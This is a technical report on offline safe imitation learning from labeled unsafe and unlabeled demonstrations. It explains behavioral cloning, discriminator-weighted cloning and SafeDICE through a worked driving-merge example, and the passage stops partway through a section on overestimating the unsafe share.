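# Offline safe imitation learning from labeled unsafe demonstrations

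## Learning from a few demonstrations labeled unsafe and many left unlabeled

Offline safe imitation learning is a branch of machine learning that trains an agent to perform a task safely, using recordings of past behavior, some of it dangerous. Imitation learning generally copies recorded actions instead of maximizing a score. "Offline" means that the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and cannot try actions to see what happens. The recordings include no rewards or measures of harm. A small set of them is labeled "unsafe", and a much larger set, which mixes safe and unsafe behavior, is unlabeled.

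Driving is the standard example. A developer has a large archive of unsorted, ordinary human driving and a few recordings of known violations, such as running red lights or driving too close to other vehicles (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, *SafeMIL*, 2025). The natural approach is to train on the archive. Imitation learning for automated driving goes back to ALVINN, a neural network that turned camera images directly into steering commands (*Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, 2026). Copying logged human trajectories is still the standard approach for systems that drive end to end with one model (*RedLight-VLA*, 2026).

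But some drivers in the archive also run red lights, and it is hard to tell how many. For *DriveJudge* (2026), annotators watched clips of human driving and judged whether the driver followed reasonable practice in the circumstances. They marked 15.3% of the two-second windows as failures. The project chose clips that rule-based metrics had scored badly, so the share in everyday driving is presumably lower.

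### Why unsafe recordings are the cheaper label

Work on safe learning usually starts from a cost function, which assigns each moment of behavior a number for how badly it breaks a constraint. Benchmarks supply this function, but Haroon and Fleming (2026) point out in *Certified Safety Curation* that writing it is the hard part elsewhere. For example, a two-meter gap to the next car is harmless in a traffic jam but reckless on a highway. Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026), in *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL*, call it intractable at scale to have experts score an existing archive step by step. They observe that human supervisors and automatic monitors tend to give a much coarser signal by stopping a run when it goes wrong.

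Labels for whole recordings, however, often exist already because someone collected them for another purpose. *SafeDICE* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023), the first paper devoted to this setting, cites black-box data from crashed vehicles and toxic replies that chatbot users report. Unsafe recordings also contain information that recordings of good driving lack. An expert driver rarely comes near a rule boundary, so expert logs give a model few examples of approaching one. *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring* (2026) makes this point and adds that a model that scores behavior needs examples from both sides of the boundary to locate it.

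Labeling a recording unsafe takes little effort, partly because the label covers the whole recording and doesn't mark when the violation happened. If a driver runs a red light in the ninth minute after driving lawfully for eight, all nine minutes go into the unsafe set. The stop signal that Gelo and colleagues study at least marks the moment of the violation. An unsafe label also doesn't show what the driver should have done instead, so the learner can only infer that from the unlabeled recordings.

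### Policies, costs and the constraint

A state s describes the situation at one time step (the positions and speeds of the cars, the color of the light), and an action a is what the driver does in it. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Running a policy produces a trajectory, which is a sequence of alternating states and actions. Every step has a reward r(s, a) for progress on the task and a cost c(s, a) ≥ 0 for violating a safety constraint. A trajectory's return is the sum of its rewards, and its cost is the sum of its step costs. Benchmarks mostly report plain sums, while the theory multiplies the reward or cost at step t by γ^t, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less.

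A constrained Markov decision process combines these pieces with the rule by which actions lead from one state to the next. ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.) Its goal is to find the policy that solves

maximize J_r(π) = E[Σ_t γ^t r(s_t, a_t)]  subject to  J_c(π) = E[Σ_t γ^t c(s_t, a_t)] ≤ b,

where E is the average over trajectories that π produces and b is the cost budget. A policy can therefore count as safe and still incur some cost, provided the average stays within b.

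In offline safe imitation learning, the learner is given neither the reward r nor the cost c. It has a small set of unsafe demonstrations, D_N, and a large set of unlabeled data, D_U, both containing only states and actions. From these it must produce a policy that would do well on the problem above. Researchers use the true rewards and costs afterwards to evaluate the policy. On a real road, a developer could do this only by letting the policy drive the car. Jang and colleagues therefore object to methods that need repeated tuning, because testing each setting means deploying a policy that may be unsafe.

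Much of the mathematics deals with how often a policy finds itself in a given situation doing a given thing. The occupancy distribution records this:

d_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a).

The sum runs over all time steps from zero, and the factor (1 − γ) makes the values add up to one. Dividing d_π(s, a) by its total over all actions in s gives the policy, π(a|s). Averaging the step cost under d_π and dividing by (1 − γ) gives J_c(π). So finding the right occupancy distribution gives a learner the right policy and determines that policy's cost.

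Not every table of numbers is the occupancy distribution of some policy, because a car can only be in a state that it started in or drove to. Seo, Shyn and colleagues (2026), in *DexDICE*, write the requirement, known as the Bellman flow constraint, as

Σ_a d(s, a) = (1 − γ) ρ_0(s) + γ Σ_{s′, a′} T(s | s′, a′) d(s′, a′)  for every state s,

with ρ_0 the distribution of starting states and T the probability of moving from one state to the next. Time spent in a state has to equal time spent arriving there.

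### What cloning does to a mixed archive

Behavioral cloning, the simplest form of imitation, treats the recordings as a supervised learning problem. It picks the policy that makes the recorded actions most likely by minimizing the average of −log π(a|s) over the data. When states are few enough to list, the cloned policy takes action a in state s with probability n(s, a)/n(s), where n(s) is the number of visits to state s and n(s, a) is the number of times the driver then took action a (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023, *Theoretical Analysis of Offline Imitation With Supplementary Dataset*).

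Weighted behavioral cloning multiplies each term of the loss by a weight w(s, a), which makes the learned policy proportional to w(s, a) n(s, a). An action with weight zero therefore has probability zero under the policy.

To say what the archive contains, Jang and colleagues assume that two policies produced it, a safe one with occupancy distribution d_P and an unsafe one with d_N. The unlabeled data then follow

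d_U = (1 − α) d_P + α d_N,

where α, the unsafe share, is the fraction of the data that comes from the unsafe policy. The learner does not know α. (The split into two clean parts is a disputed assumption; Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026), in *OSIL*, object that real trajectories range over many degrees of cost.)

The mixture equation explains why cloning the archive fails. The Bellman flow constraint is linear in d, so if d_P and d_N both satisfy it, d_U does too. It is therefore the occupancy distribution of an actual policy, and that policy is the one with the action frequencies of the archive, i.e., the clone. Its expected cost follows at once:

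J_c(clone) = (1 − α) J_c(safe policy) + α J_c(unsafe policy).

The clone's cost includes the unsafe policy's cost, weighted by the unsafe share of the archive. A larger archive with the same α or a bigger network doesn't change this, since either only brings the clone closer to d_U.

Li and colleagues proved a version of this for rewards. Suppose an expert supplies a share η of the data and a worse policy supplies the rest. A policy cloned from all the data then earns less reward than the expert by at most (1 − η) times the difference in reward between the two policies, plus a term that shrinks as data accumulate. They also constructed a task in which the first term remains however much data there is. Their 1 − η corresponds to α.

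They also found that the gap disappears if the other policy is as good as the expert, or if it only visits states that the expert never enters. In tests on four simulated robots with a single expert trajectory, cloning all the data even beat cloning the expert alone when the extra data came from another agent's training history. It did worse when the extra data paired the expert's states with noisy actions. Bad driving looks more like the second case, because careful and reckless drivers reach the same intersections and do different things there.

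The unsafe share can also be higher in the states where safety matters most. In a given state s, the fraction of recorded actions that come from the unsafe policy is α d_N(s)/d_U(s), where d(s) is the time spent in s, whatever the action. Suppose α is 0.4 and reckless drivers end up a car's length behind another vehicle three times as often as careful ones. Reckless drivers then supply 1.2/(0.6 + 1.2), or two thirds, of the recorded actions in that state, so the clone imitates them there two thirds of the time.

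### A running example: one merge, three actions

A single decision is enough to show how the methods differ. A driver reaches a merge with traffic alongside and can yield, keep speed or cut in. Cutting in is the dangerous choice. Because this example has only one state, an occupancy distribution is just a list of action probabilities.

| Action | Safe policy, d_P | Unsafe policy, d_N | Unlabeled data, d_U (α = 0.4) |
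|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Keep speed | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Cut in | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.31 |

The last column is 0.6 times the first plus 0.4 times the second. For cutting in, that is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.70 = 0.31. A clone of the archive therefore cuts in 31% of the time, while the safe policy does so 5% of the time. The difference of 26 percentage points is α × (0.70 − 0.05), with α = 0.4.

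Weighted cloning could repair this completely if the weights were right. The ideal weight, d_P/d_U, is 1.50 for yielding, 1.21 for keeping speed and 0.16 for cutting in. Multiplying the last column by these weights gives back the first. But the learner has samples from only the other two columns and doesn't know α, which is not enough to determine the first column. If α were 0.2, a safe policy that yields 47.5% of the time, keeps speed 31.25% and cuts in 21.25% would produce the same archive. Any method that recovers the safe policy's 5% rate of cutting in therefore needs more information, usually an assumption about how the safe and unsafe policies differ.

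### How much unsafe behavior clones copy in practice

In experiments, removing unsafe trajectories before cloning made the policy much safer on some tasks, but not all tasks needed it. Haroon and Fleming cloned policies from datasets in DSRL, a public collection for safe reinforcement learning, first using all the trajectories and then only those within the cost budget. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot with a speed limit and a budget of 20, the policy cloned from all the data had a cost of 175. The policy cloned from the safe trajectories had a cost of 6 and practically the same reward (2,871 against 2,876). On Walker2d, the policy cloned from all the data was already within budget, at 10. On Hopper, filtering reduced the cost from 131 to 18 but also reduced the reward from 993 to 365, so a safe subset does not guarantee a capable policy. The filter also needs a safety label on every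 trajectory, which the unlabeled setting lacks.

Jang and colleagues tested this setting on a simulated walking robot with a limit on joint speed, using 10 unsafe demonstrations and 2,000 unlabeled ones. Safe demonstrations had an average cost of 56 and unsafe ones 378, though both had returns of about 940. A policy cloned from the unlabeled data had an average cost of 152, as the mixture formula predicts, but its average cost in the worst 10% of runs (the CVaR 10% cost) was 531.

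The problem is easier when safe and unsafe demonstrations have equal returns, because a learner can then imitate the safe part of the archive without losing return. Definitions in the field often assume this. Burnwal and colleagues, for example, define both safe and unsafe trajectories as having high return. But in one of Jang and colleagues' tasks, where a robot presses a series of buttons while avoiding hazards, the safe demonstrations had an average return of 8.3 and the unsafe ones 21.9.

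### Two neighboring problems

Offline safe reinforcement learning also works from fixed data under a cost limit, but its data include rewards and costs. In the formulation of *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026), every entry in the dataset holds a state, an action, the next state, a reward and a cost. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) introduced the DSRL datasets, which also store a reward and a cost for each step. A learner with this information can compute that cutting in has a high cost. An imitation learner could first estimate the missing rewards and costs and then apply these methods, but Seo and colleagues consider such estimates unreliable when the unlabeled data are a hidden mixture of safe and unsafe steps.

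Ordinary imitation learning has no rewards or costs either, but it does have expert demonstrations. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the usual task as replicating the behavior in them. *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do* (Hoang, Mai and colleagues, 2025) sets out a common offline variant that pairs a few expert demonstrations with a larger unlabeled set. The present problem resembles that variant, except that the labeled demonstrations are unsafe. The difference matters because labeled expert demonstrations at the merge would be samples from (0.60, 0.35, 0.05), the distribution the learner wants to copy. Unsafe demonstrations are samples from (0.10, 0.20, 0.70). They are evidence against cutting in but provide little information about how to divide the remaining probability between yielding and keeping speed.

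### Five ways to use the unsafe examples

Researchers have proposed five main approaches. The first trains a classifier to distinguish the unsafe demonstrations from the archive, then clones the archive, giving less weight to actions the classifier scores as more unsafe. SafeDICE instead estimates α, subtracts α d_N from d_U, and imitates the remainder, though SafeMIL and OSIL both later reported safer policies. *UNIQ* (Hoang, Mai and Varakantham, 2024) trains the policy to differ as much as possible from the unsafe demonstrations and uses the archive to help estimate that difference. SafeMIL and OSIL learn a cost function that scores unsafe trajectories above unlabeled ones, then train a policy to avoid high-cost behavior. The last approach is to collect better labels. Hoang and colleagues add expert demonstrations to the unsafe ones, and Seo and colleagues combine demonstrations known to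 be safe with others known to perform well.

Notation differs between papers. In SafeMIL, α is the share of safe trajectories, the opposite of its meaning here. The P in Seo and colleagues' d_P stands for "performant", and a performant policy may well be unsafe.

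## Weighting each unlabeled action by how unsafe a classifier finds it

Discriminator-weighted behavioral cloning (DWBC) gets the weights for cloning from a classifier. Xu, Zhan and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Discriminator-Weighted Offline Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* for learners that have a few expert demonstrations, and later researchers reversed it to work with unsafe ones. The method is appealingly simple because the learner trains one classifier, called a discriminator, and one policy, both by ordinary supervised learning, without estimating a reward or a long-run value. In a timing test by Xu and colleagues, DWBC took 1 hour 44 minutes to train, and plain cloning took 52 minutes. A method that learned a reward and then ran offline reinforcement learning on it took more than seven times as long as cloning.

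### The original version, with expert demonstrations

The original learner has a small expert set and a large mixed set. Its discriminator gives each state-action pair a score h(s, a) between 0 and 1. (The papers write this score as d, which this report uses for occupancy distributions.) Training the discriminator to push scores toward 1 on the expert set and toward 0 on the mixed set would teach it to reject the expert-like behavior in the mixed set. Xu and colleagues therefore add a correction from positive-unlabeled learning, with a parameter η for the share of expert behavior in the mixed set.

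The discriminator also takes a third input, log π(a|s), the log-probability that the current policy gives the recorded action. Xu and colleagues justify it with an example. Suppose the expert set holds only the last parts of expert trajectories, while the mixed set holds the first parts, along with poor trajectories. The expert steps in the mixed set then resemble the poor steps more than they resemble the expert set, because both occur near the starting state. This makes them hard to identify from state and action alone. A policy trained on expert data, however, tends to give expert actions a higher probability, so log π helps the discriminator identify them. Better scores then produce better cloning weights, which improve the policy.

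Xu and colleagues derive the weights by having the policy maximize the discriminator's loss. A pair from the mixed set gets weight 1/(1 − h), and a pair from the expert set gets a constant minus η/(h(1 − h)). They keep h between 0.1 and 0.9, set the constant to 7.5 and set η to 0.5, so weights run from 1.1 to 10 in the mixed set and from 1.9 to 5.5 in the expert set. Because the expert weights stay positive, the policy keeps learning from the expert set even when the discriminator is completely wrong, as it may be early in training.

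### Reversing the labels

Jang and colleagues adapted DWBC to unsafe demonstrations as a point of comparison for SafeDICE, and Burnwal and colleagues did the same for SafeMIL. In this version a high score h means "unsafe". If someone had labeled the whole archive, the discriminator could minimize an ordinary classification loss,

α E_N[−log h] + (1 − α) E_P[−log(1 − h)],

where E_N, E_P and E_U are averages over unsafe, safe and unlabeled data. The second term needs examples known to be safe, and the learner has none. But the mixture equation says that (1 − α) d_P = d_U − α d_N, so

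(1 − α) E_P[−log(1 − h)] = E_U[−log(1 − h)] − α E_N[−log(1 − h)].

The learner has data for both averages on the right. Since it doesn't know α, it uses a guess, η. The result is the negative-unlabeled loss:

L(h) = η E_N[−log h] + E_U[−log(1 − h)] − η E_N[−log(1 − h)].

The middle term treats every step in the archive as safe, and the last term cancels the error this causes for the unsafe steps. *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (Xu and Denil, 2019) had already used a version of this loss in imitation learning, with successful demonstrations as the labeled class instead of unsafe ones.

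The policy then clones the actions in the archive, weighting each by 1 − h(s, a), by minimizing the average of −(1 − h(s, a)) log π(a|s) over D_U. Only the discriminator trains on the unsafe demonstrations.

### What the best possible discriminator does

The log π input can be set aside here. For any given policy, s and a already determine log π(a|s), so this input cannot change the best score for a pair. It can only make that score easier to learn from limited data. (It probably helps less in the reversed version, where the policy starts out by imitating a partly unsafe archive.)

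For a single state-action pair, the loss is

−η d_N log h − (d_U − η d_N) log(1 − h).

If d_U is larger than η d_N, this has one minimum. Setting the derivative to zero gives η d_N/h = (d_U − η d_N)/(1 − h), and therefore

h = η d_N/d_U.

The cloning weight is then 1 − h = (d_U − η d_N)/d_U. Multiplying the archive's distribution d_U by this weight gives d_U − η d_N, which removes η times the unsafe distribution d_N without an explicit subtraction. When η equals α, the result is (1 − α) d_P, and the policy cloned from it is exactly the safe policy.

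When η is too small, the weighted data are still a mixture of d_P and d_N, with an unsafe share of (α − η)/(1 − η). With α = 0.4 and η = 0.3, for example, the unsafe share falls from 40% to about 14%.

The weights measure only how closely a pair resembles the unsafe demonstrations. A pair that never occurs in them has h = 0 and keeps its full weight, even if the driving was clumsy. DWBC therefore depends on the rest of the archive being worth copying.

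### Back to the merge

In the running example, cutting in happens 31% of the time in the archive and 5% of the time under the safe policy. The table shows the policy each discriminator would produce, assuming unlimited data and perfect training.

| Discriminator | Yield | Keep speed | Cut in |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain cloning) | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Plain, no correction | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
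| η = 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| η = 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| η = 0.4 (the true share) | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| η = 0.443 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| η above 0.443 | no minimum | no minimum | no minimum |

The plain discriminator minimizes the two-term loss E_N[−log h] + E_U[−log(1 − h)], so its best score is d_N/(d_N + d_U). For cutting in, this score is 0.70/1.01, or 0.69, which gives the action a weight of 1 − 0.69 = 0.31. Yielding gets a weight of 0.80, and keeping speed gets 0.59. Multiplying these weights by the archive's action probabilities and rescaling gives a 16% rate of cutting in, about half the archive's rate. The plain discriminator can't do much better because its loss counts the archive's unsafe drivers as safe. Even an action that the safe policy never takes would keep a weight of α/(1 + α), or 0.29 here.

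With η = 0.4, the weights are 0.90, 0.72 and 0.10, and they recover the safe policy exactly. With η = 0.2, the policy cuts in 21% of the time, which is worse than with no correction. Section 1 gave this same policy as the alternative explanation of the archive, which would be right if α were 0.2, so choosing η in effect means choosing between such explanations.

The ceiling on η is 0.443 because that is the smallest value of d_U/d_N, which occurs for cutting in (0.31/0.70). When η is above the ceiling, d_U − η d_N is negative for that action. At η = 0.6 it equals −0.11, and the loss for cutting in becomes −0.42 log h + 0.11 log(1 − h). As the score h approaches 1, the second term falls toward minus infinity, so training can always lower the loss by pushing h closer to 1.

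In general the ceiling is α + (1 − α) times the smallest value of d_P/d_N. If there is something that unsafe drivers do and safe drivers never do, the smallest ratio is zero and the ceiling is α itself. A clean difference between safe and unsafe behavior thus leaves no room to overestimate. (SafeDICE takes this ceiling as its estimate of α.)

### Why results swing with η

Jang and colleagues trained the reversed DWBC on Walker, a simulated walking robot, with η set to 0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and once without the correction. They describe its performance as very sensitive to η. Training was unstable, and some runs "degenerated", meaning the policy fell into abnormal behavior instead of doing the task.

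The merge example would produce a similar pattern, with only one of the eight values, 0.4, working well. It reduces the rate of cutting in to 5%. The four smallest values leave the rate at 27% to 31%, about the same as plain cloning, and 0.2 gives 21%. The values 0.6 and 0.8 are above the ceiling, so the objective has no minimum.

Going over the ceiling matters mainly because a neural network computes all the scores with the same parameters. Training that keeps pushing one score up can raise others too, and if most scores approach 1, most weights approach zero and the policy has little left to learn from. This could explain the degenerate runs, although Jang and colleagues did not trace their cause. If each action had its own separate score, going over the ceiling would matter little. Cutting in would get a weight of zero, and at η = 0.6 the policy would yield two thirds of the time and keep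 speed otherwise.

*Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator* (Kiryo, Niu and colleagues, 2017) showed that this kind of loss can lack a lower bound even when η is exactly right, if the model is flexible enough and the data are finite. In a continuous task, no archived step exactly matches a labeled unsafe one. A flexible network can therefore learn to pick out the individual labeled steps, where d_U is zero in the sample and d_U − η d_N is negative for every positive η.

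The last two terms of the loss together estimate (1 − α) E_P[−log(1 − h)], which cannot be negative. Kiryo and colleagues' remedy is therefore to replace the two terms with zero whenever their sum is negative. Neither Jang and colleagues nor Burnwal and colleagues include this step in the reversed DWBC losses they give, but Jang and colleagues did add a gradient penalty, which limits how sharply the score can change between similar inputs.

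A small labeled set, like the 10 unsafe demonstrations on Walker, makes the scores less reliable too. *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control* (2026), which builds on DWBC with expert data, warns that a severe imbalance between the labeled set and the rest of the data tends to bias the discriminator's decision boundary. It proposes an extra regularization term to counter this bias.

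### Choosing η without running the policy

Jang and colleagues chose η for their main comparison by training with all eight values and keeping the one that performed best. Choosing η this way for a driving system would mean testing eight policies in traffic, some of which would probably fail as the Walker runs did.

The training loss can't replace that test. *A Variational Approach for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2019) points out that if the share is optimized too, the loss has a trivial minimum at a share of 1, where the classifier puts everything in the labeled class. The paper concludes that the share has to be estimated separately unless some examples of the other class (in this setting, demonstrations known to be safe) are available for validation.

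Xu and colleagues can compare policies offline by feeding the trained discriminator expert state-action pairs along with each candidate policy's log π, then averaging the scores. In three simulated tasks with nine policies each, the averages ranked almost every pair of policies correctly. But this again requires expert demonstrations, as does the method in *Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations via Meta-Learning An Action Ranker* (2024), whose discriminator learns how to weight the data.

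A developer could instead label a random sample of the archive by hand. If 40 of 100 recordings were unsafe, the 95% confidence interval for α would be about 0.30 to 0.50. At the merge, η = 0.30 gives a 14% rate of cutting in, and η = 0.50 is over the ceiling.

It also matters whether the unsafe demonstrations came from the unlabeled pool. *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* (2025) shows that removing the labeled examples from the pool changes their class's share of what remains and biases the loss. Suppose an archive has 2,000 recordings, 800 of them unsafe, and a reviewer moves 200 of the unsafe ones into D_N. The unsafe share of the remaining recordings is then 600 out of 1,800, or one third. The original 0.4 would be too high, and at the merge it would exceed the new ceiling of 0.38.

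### Whether a rough estimate is enough

Defenders of this kind of loss can reply that η need not be exact. In the merge calculation, a modest underestimate of η = 0.3 still removes more than half of the cutting in. Kiryo and colleagues tested their corrected loss with shares between 0.8 and 1.2 times the true one, on four image, text and numerical datasets. On handwritten digits, any error made the classifier worse, and underestimates did more harm than overestimates. On the other three datasets, a share 10% too high did at least as well as the true one. *A Simple Solution for Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples* (2023), which trains a positive-unlabeled discriminator on expert examples, reports that its results were not sensitive to the share.

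Xu and colleagues' own experiments include a far larger error. They used η = 0.5 on all 36 of their datasets. In one dataset for the simulated runner HalfCheetah, only 3 of the 1,003 trajectories in the mixed set, about 0.3% of the steps, came from the expert. DWBC still scored 44 on a scale where the expert scores 100, while cloning the seven labeled expert trajectories scored 25.

These results don't carry over easily to unsafe demonstrations. The original DWBC always clones its expert set, so a bad η affects only what the policy learns from the mixed set. The reversed version clones only actions weighted by the discriminator, so a bad η affects everything the policy learns. The tolerance for overestimates that Kiryo and colleagues reported also depends on the step that keeps the loss from going negative. Xu and Denil used that step and still found that η mattered when they trained a simulated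 robot arm to lift an object. A low value made the discriminator classify every trajectory as a failure, and a high value made it classify every one as a success. A value of 0.5 worked best, but they report that the best value depends on the task and the data, and they leave a principled way of choosing it to future work.

Burnwal and colleagues came closest to testing the reply in the unsafe setting, by fixing η at 0.5 for all six tasks. The average cost was higher than plain cloning's on five tasks, though the confidence intervals overlapped on four of those five. A poorly chosen η below the ceiling cannot explain the higher costs, because in the exact derivation every η below the ceiling gives a lower cost than cloning. Either 0.5 was above the ceiling on some tasks or the discriminator had learned poor scores from its 50 unsafe trajectories. Jang and colleagues tuned η on each task and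 got better results, including an average cost of 106 on Walker against 152 for cloning. However, Jang, Hoang, Burnwal and their respective colleagues all reported better overall results from their own methods than from this weighting.

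## Subtracting the unsafe behavior from the unlabeled data

SafeDICE starts with the mixture equation, d_U = (1 − α) d_P + α d_N, and solves it for the safe distribution:

d_P = (d_U − α d_N)/(1 − α).

Jang and colleagues train a policy to match the right-hand side. At the merge, subtracting 0.4 times the unsafe policy's probabilities from the archive's probabilities gives 0.36, 0.21 and 0.03. Dividing these by 0.6 gives the safe policy's probabilities of 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05.

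The first half of SafeDICE treats α as known and turns the subtraction into a loss that the learner can compute from samples. The second half picks α from the same data, which is why Jang and colleagues call the method hyperparameter-free.

### From a subtraction to a loss

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(d ‖ q) = Σ d log(d/q), measures how far a distribution d is from another distribution q. It is zero when the two are equal and infinite when d gives any probability to something that q rules out. SafeDICE looks for the distribution d that solves

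minimize KL(d ‖ (d_U − α d_N)/(1 − α))  subject to the Bellman flow constraint,

where the constraint guarantees that d is the occupancy distribution of an actual policy. (Jang and colleagues also considered maximizing the KL divergence from d_N. They rejected this because KL has no upper bound, so training could push it toward infinity.)

To handle the constraint, SafeDICE gives each state a Lagrange multiplier ν(s), which acts as a price for violating the constraint there. The learner then maximizes over d and minimizes over ν the quantity

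−KL(d ‖ (d_U − α d_N)/(1 − α)) + Σ_s ν(s) [(1 − γ) ρ_0(s) + γ Σ_{s′, a′} T(s | s′, a′) d(s′, a′) − Σ_a d(s, a)].

The term in square brackets is zero when the constraint holds in state s. If it is nonzero in any state, some choice of ν makes the total arbitrarily low, so the best d must satisfy the constraint in every state.

Apart from the starting-state term, everything here is an average under d, and computing it directly would mean running the policy. SafeDICE instead writes d as w d_U, where the correction w(s, a) = d(s, a)/d_U(s, a) says how much more or less often the new policy should do something than the archive does. (DICE stands for "distribution correction estimation".) Averages under d then become weighted averages over the archive, and the logarithm inside the KL divergence splits into log w − r_α, with

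r_α(s, a) = log[(d_U − α d_N)/((1 − α) d_U)].

The objective is now

(1 − γ) E_{ρ_0}[ν(s)] + E_U[w (A_ν − log w)],  where A_ν(s, a) = r_α(s, a) + γ E[ν(s′)] − ν(s)

and s′ is the next state. The term r_α works like a reward, although it has nothing to do with the hidden task reward. It is positive where the safe policy does something more often than the archive and negative where it does it less often. At the merge it is 0.41 for yielding, 0.19 for keeping speed and −1.82 for cutting in.

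A discriminator supplies r_α. Jang and colleagues train it with the plain two-term loss, whose best output is g = d_N/(d_U + d_N). Substituting d_N/d_U = g/(1 − g) gives

r_α = log[(1 − (1 + α) g)/((1 − α)(1 − g))].

The discriminator's training doesn't involve α, so unlike in DWBC, a bad share does its damage only after the discriminator has finished training.

For a fixed ν, the best w has a closed form. Setting the derivative of w (A_ν − log w) to zero gives A_ν − log w − 1 = 0, and so

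w = exp(A_ν − 1).

With this w, the factor A_ν − log w equals 1, and only a minimization over ν remains:

minimize over ν:  (1 − γ) E_{ρ_0}[ν(s)] + E_U[exp(A_ν − 1)].

This loss is convex in ν, because A_ν is linear in ν and the exponential is convex. In practice ν is a neural network, and the loss is not convex in the network's parameters. SafeDICE takes the reduction to one convex problem from *DemoDICE* (Kim et al., 2022), which used it in imitation learning with expert demonstrations to replace unstable adversarial training of two networks. Setting the derivative with respect to each ν(s) to zero recovers the Bellman flow constraint for w d_U, so minimizing over ν enforces that constraint.

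The last step is cloning the archive, weighted by w. The merge has only one state, and the loss there is smallest when (1 − γ) ν = −1. The weights are then exp(r_α), which equal the ideal weights d_P/d_U of 1.50, 1.21 and 0.16.

The ideal weights are also bounded, because d_U − α d_N is never larger than d_U. The target is therefore at most 1/(1 − α) times the archive's distribution, and no weight exceeds 1.67 when α is 0.4. *Revisiting Distribution Correction Estimation* objects that DICE methods for expert data either assume the archive covers everything the expert does or add a penalty that distorts the goal.

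SafeDICE meets the coverage condition because its target is part of the archive, so it needs neither the penalty nor the fix that *Revisiting Distribution Correction Estimation for Offline Imitation Learning with Suboptimal Dataset* proposes.

### The loss in the code

Jang and colleagues found the exponential loss numerically unstable, and their code minimizes a different one with the same solution:

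(1 − γ) E_{ρ_0}[ν(s)] + log E_U[exp(A_ν)].

Adding a constant k to every ν(s) lowers every A_ν by (1 − γ)k. Minimizing the first loss over k alone gives exactly the second loss, which doesn't depend on k and so leaves the constant undetermined. This doesn't affect the cloning weights, because the code divides each weight exp(A_ν) by the average weight, which cancels the constant.

The logarithm helps by limiting how much each step can influence the gradient. In the first loss, a step with A_ν = 50 contributes a term of about 10²¹, which far outweighs the other terms. In the second, each step's influence is exp(A_ν) divided by the sum over the batch, so it cannot exceed 1.

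The code estimates the average inside the logarithm from batches of 512 steps, which introduces a small bias because the logarithm of a batch average does not, on average, equal the logarithm of the full average. *SoftDICE for Imitation Learning* (Sun, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) criticized an earlier imitation method, ValueDICE, for the same kind of bias.

### The same policy as DWBC, if the shares match

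With exact densities, SafeDICE and the reversed DWBC produce the same policy whenever they use the same share. Because the Bellman flow constraint is linear, (d_U − α d_N)/(1 − α) satisfies it, provided that it is nowhere negative. SafeDICE can then match its target perfectly. The best ν is the same in every state, and the cloning weight is

exp(r_α) = (1 − α d_N/d_U)/(1 − α).

DWBC's ideal weight is 1 − η d_N/d_U. When η = α, the two differ only by the constant factor 1/(1 − α), which doesn't affect the cloned policy. The multipliers return a ratio that the discriminator had already supplied.

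The equivalence requires an ideal discriminator and the weight 1 − h. Li and colleagues point out that in practice, DWBC's score isn't guaranteed to estimate a density ratio, because its discriminator also takes log π as input. When Hoang and colleagues compared UNIQ with DWBC, they weighted actions by 1/h − 1 instead of 1 − h. At the merge with η = 0.4, this weight produces a policy that yields 82% of the time, keeps speed 17% and cuts in less than 1%, so it overshoots the safe policy even with the right share.

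What separates the two methods, then, is how they choose the share and what the flow constraint does when the densities are only estimates.

### Taking the largest share the data allow

SafeDICE sets α to

α̂ = min d_U(s, a)/d_N(s, a),

where the minimum runs over all state-action pairs that the unsafe policy visits. This is the ceiling on DWBC's η, which is 0.443 at the merge. A developer could therefore compute α̂ from a plain discriminator and use it as DWBC's η.

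As with that ceiling, if m is the smallest value of d_P/d_N, then

α̂ = α + (1 − α) m.

Since m cannot be negative, α̂ never falls below the true share. At the merge m is 0.05/0.70, or 0.071.

The estimate α̂ is a known quantity in statistics, which Zhu, Fjeldsted and colleagues (2023) describe in *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* as the maximal proportion of one distribution in another. A larger α would make d_U − α d_N negative somewhere, while any smaller α is also consistent with the data. SafeDICE therefore makes the cautious assumption that the unlabeled data contain as much unsafe behavior as possible.

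The estimate is exact if unsafe drivers do at least one thing that safe drivers never do, such as running red lights. The same estimate then also applies to merges.

Zhu and colleagues give examples from other fields where no such giveaway exists. In marketing, for instance, no combination of customer features makes a purchase certain. Driving data could have the same problem if the recorded state leaves out the reason for an action. Swerving to avoid a child looks reckless if the recording doesn't show the child.

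Labeling a small, targeted set of examples would remove the bias. Zhu and colleagues show that the true share equals the ratio d_U/d_N at any chosen point times the probability that an archived example at that point belongs to the labeled class. If reviewers trace 100 archived cut-ins to their drivers and find that 90 came from unsafe ones, the estimate is 0.90 × 0.443, or 0.40. Its 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.37 to 0.43 if the ratio itself is accurate, compared with 0.30 to 0.50 from labeling 100 random recordings. If the reviewers can say only that at most 95% of cut-ins come from unsafe drivers, the estimate still falls from 0.443 to 0.42.

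### How much an overestimate matters

With α̂ = 0.443, the subtraction at the merge gives (0.638, 0.362, 0) instead of the safe policy's (0.60, 0.35, 0.05). The total variation distance between them (half the sum of the absolute differences) is 0.05.

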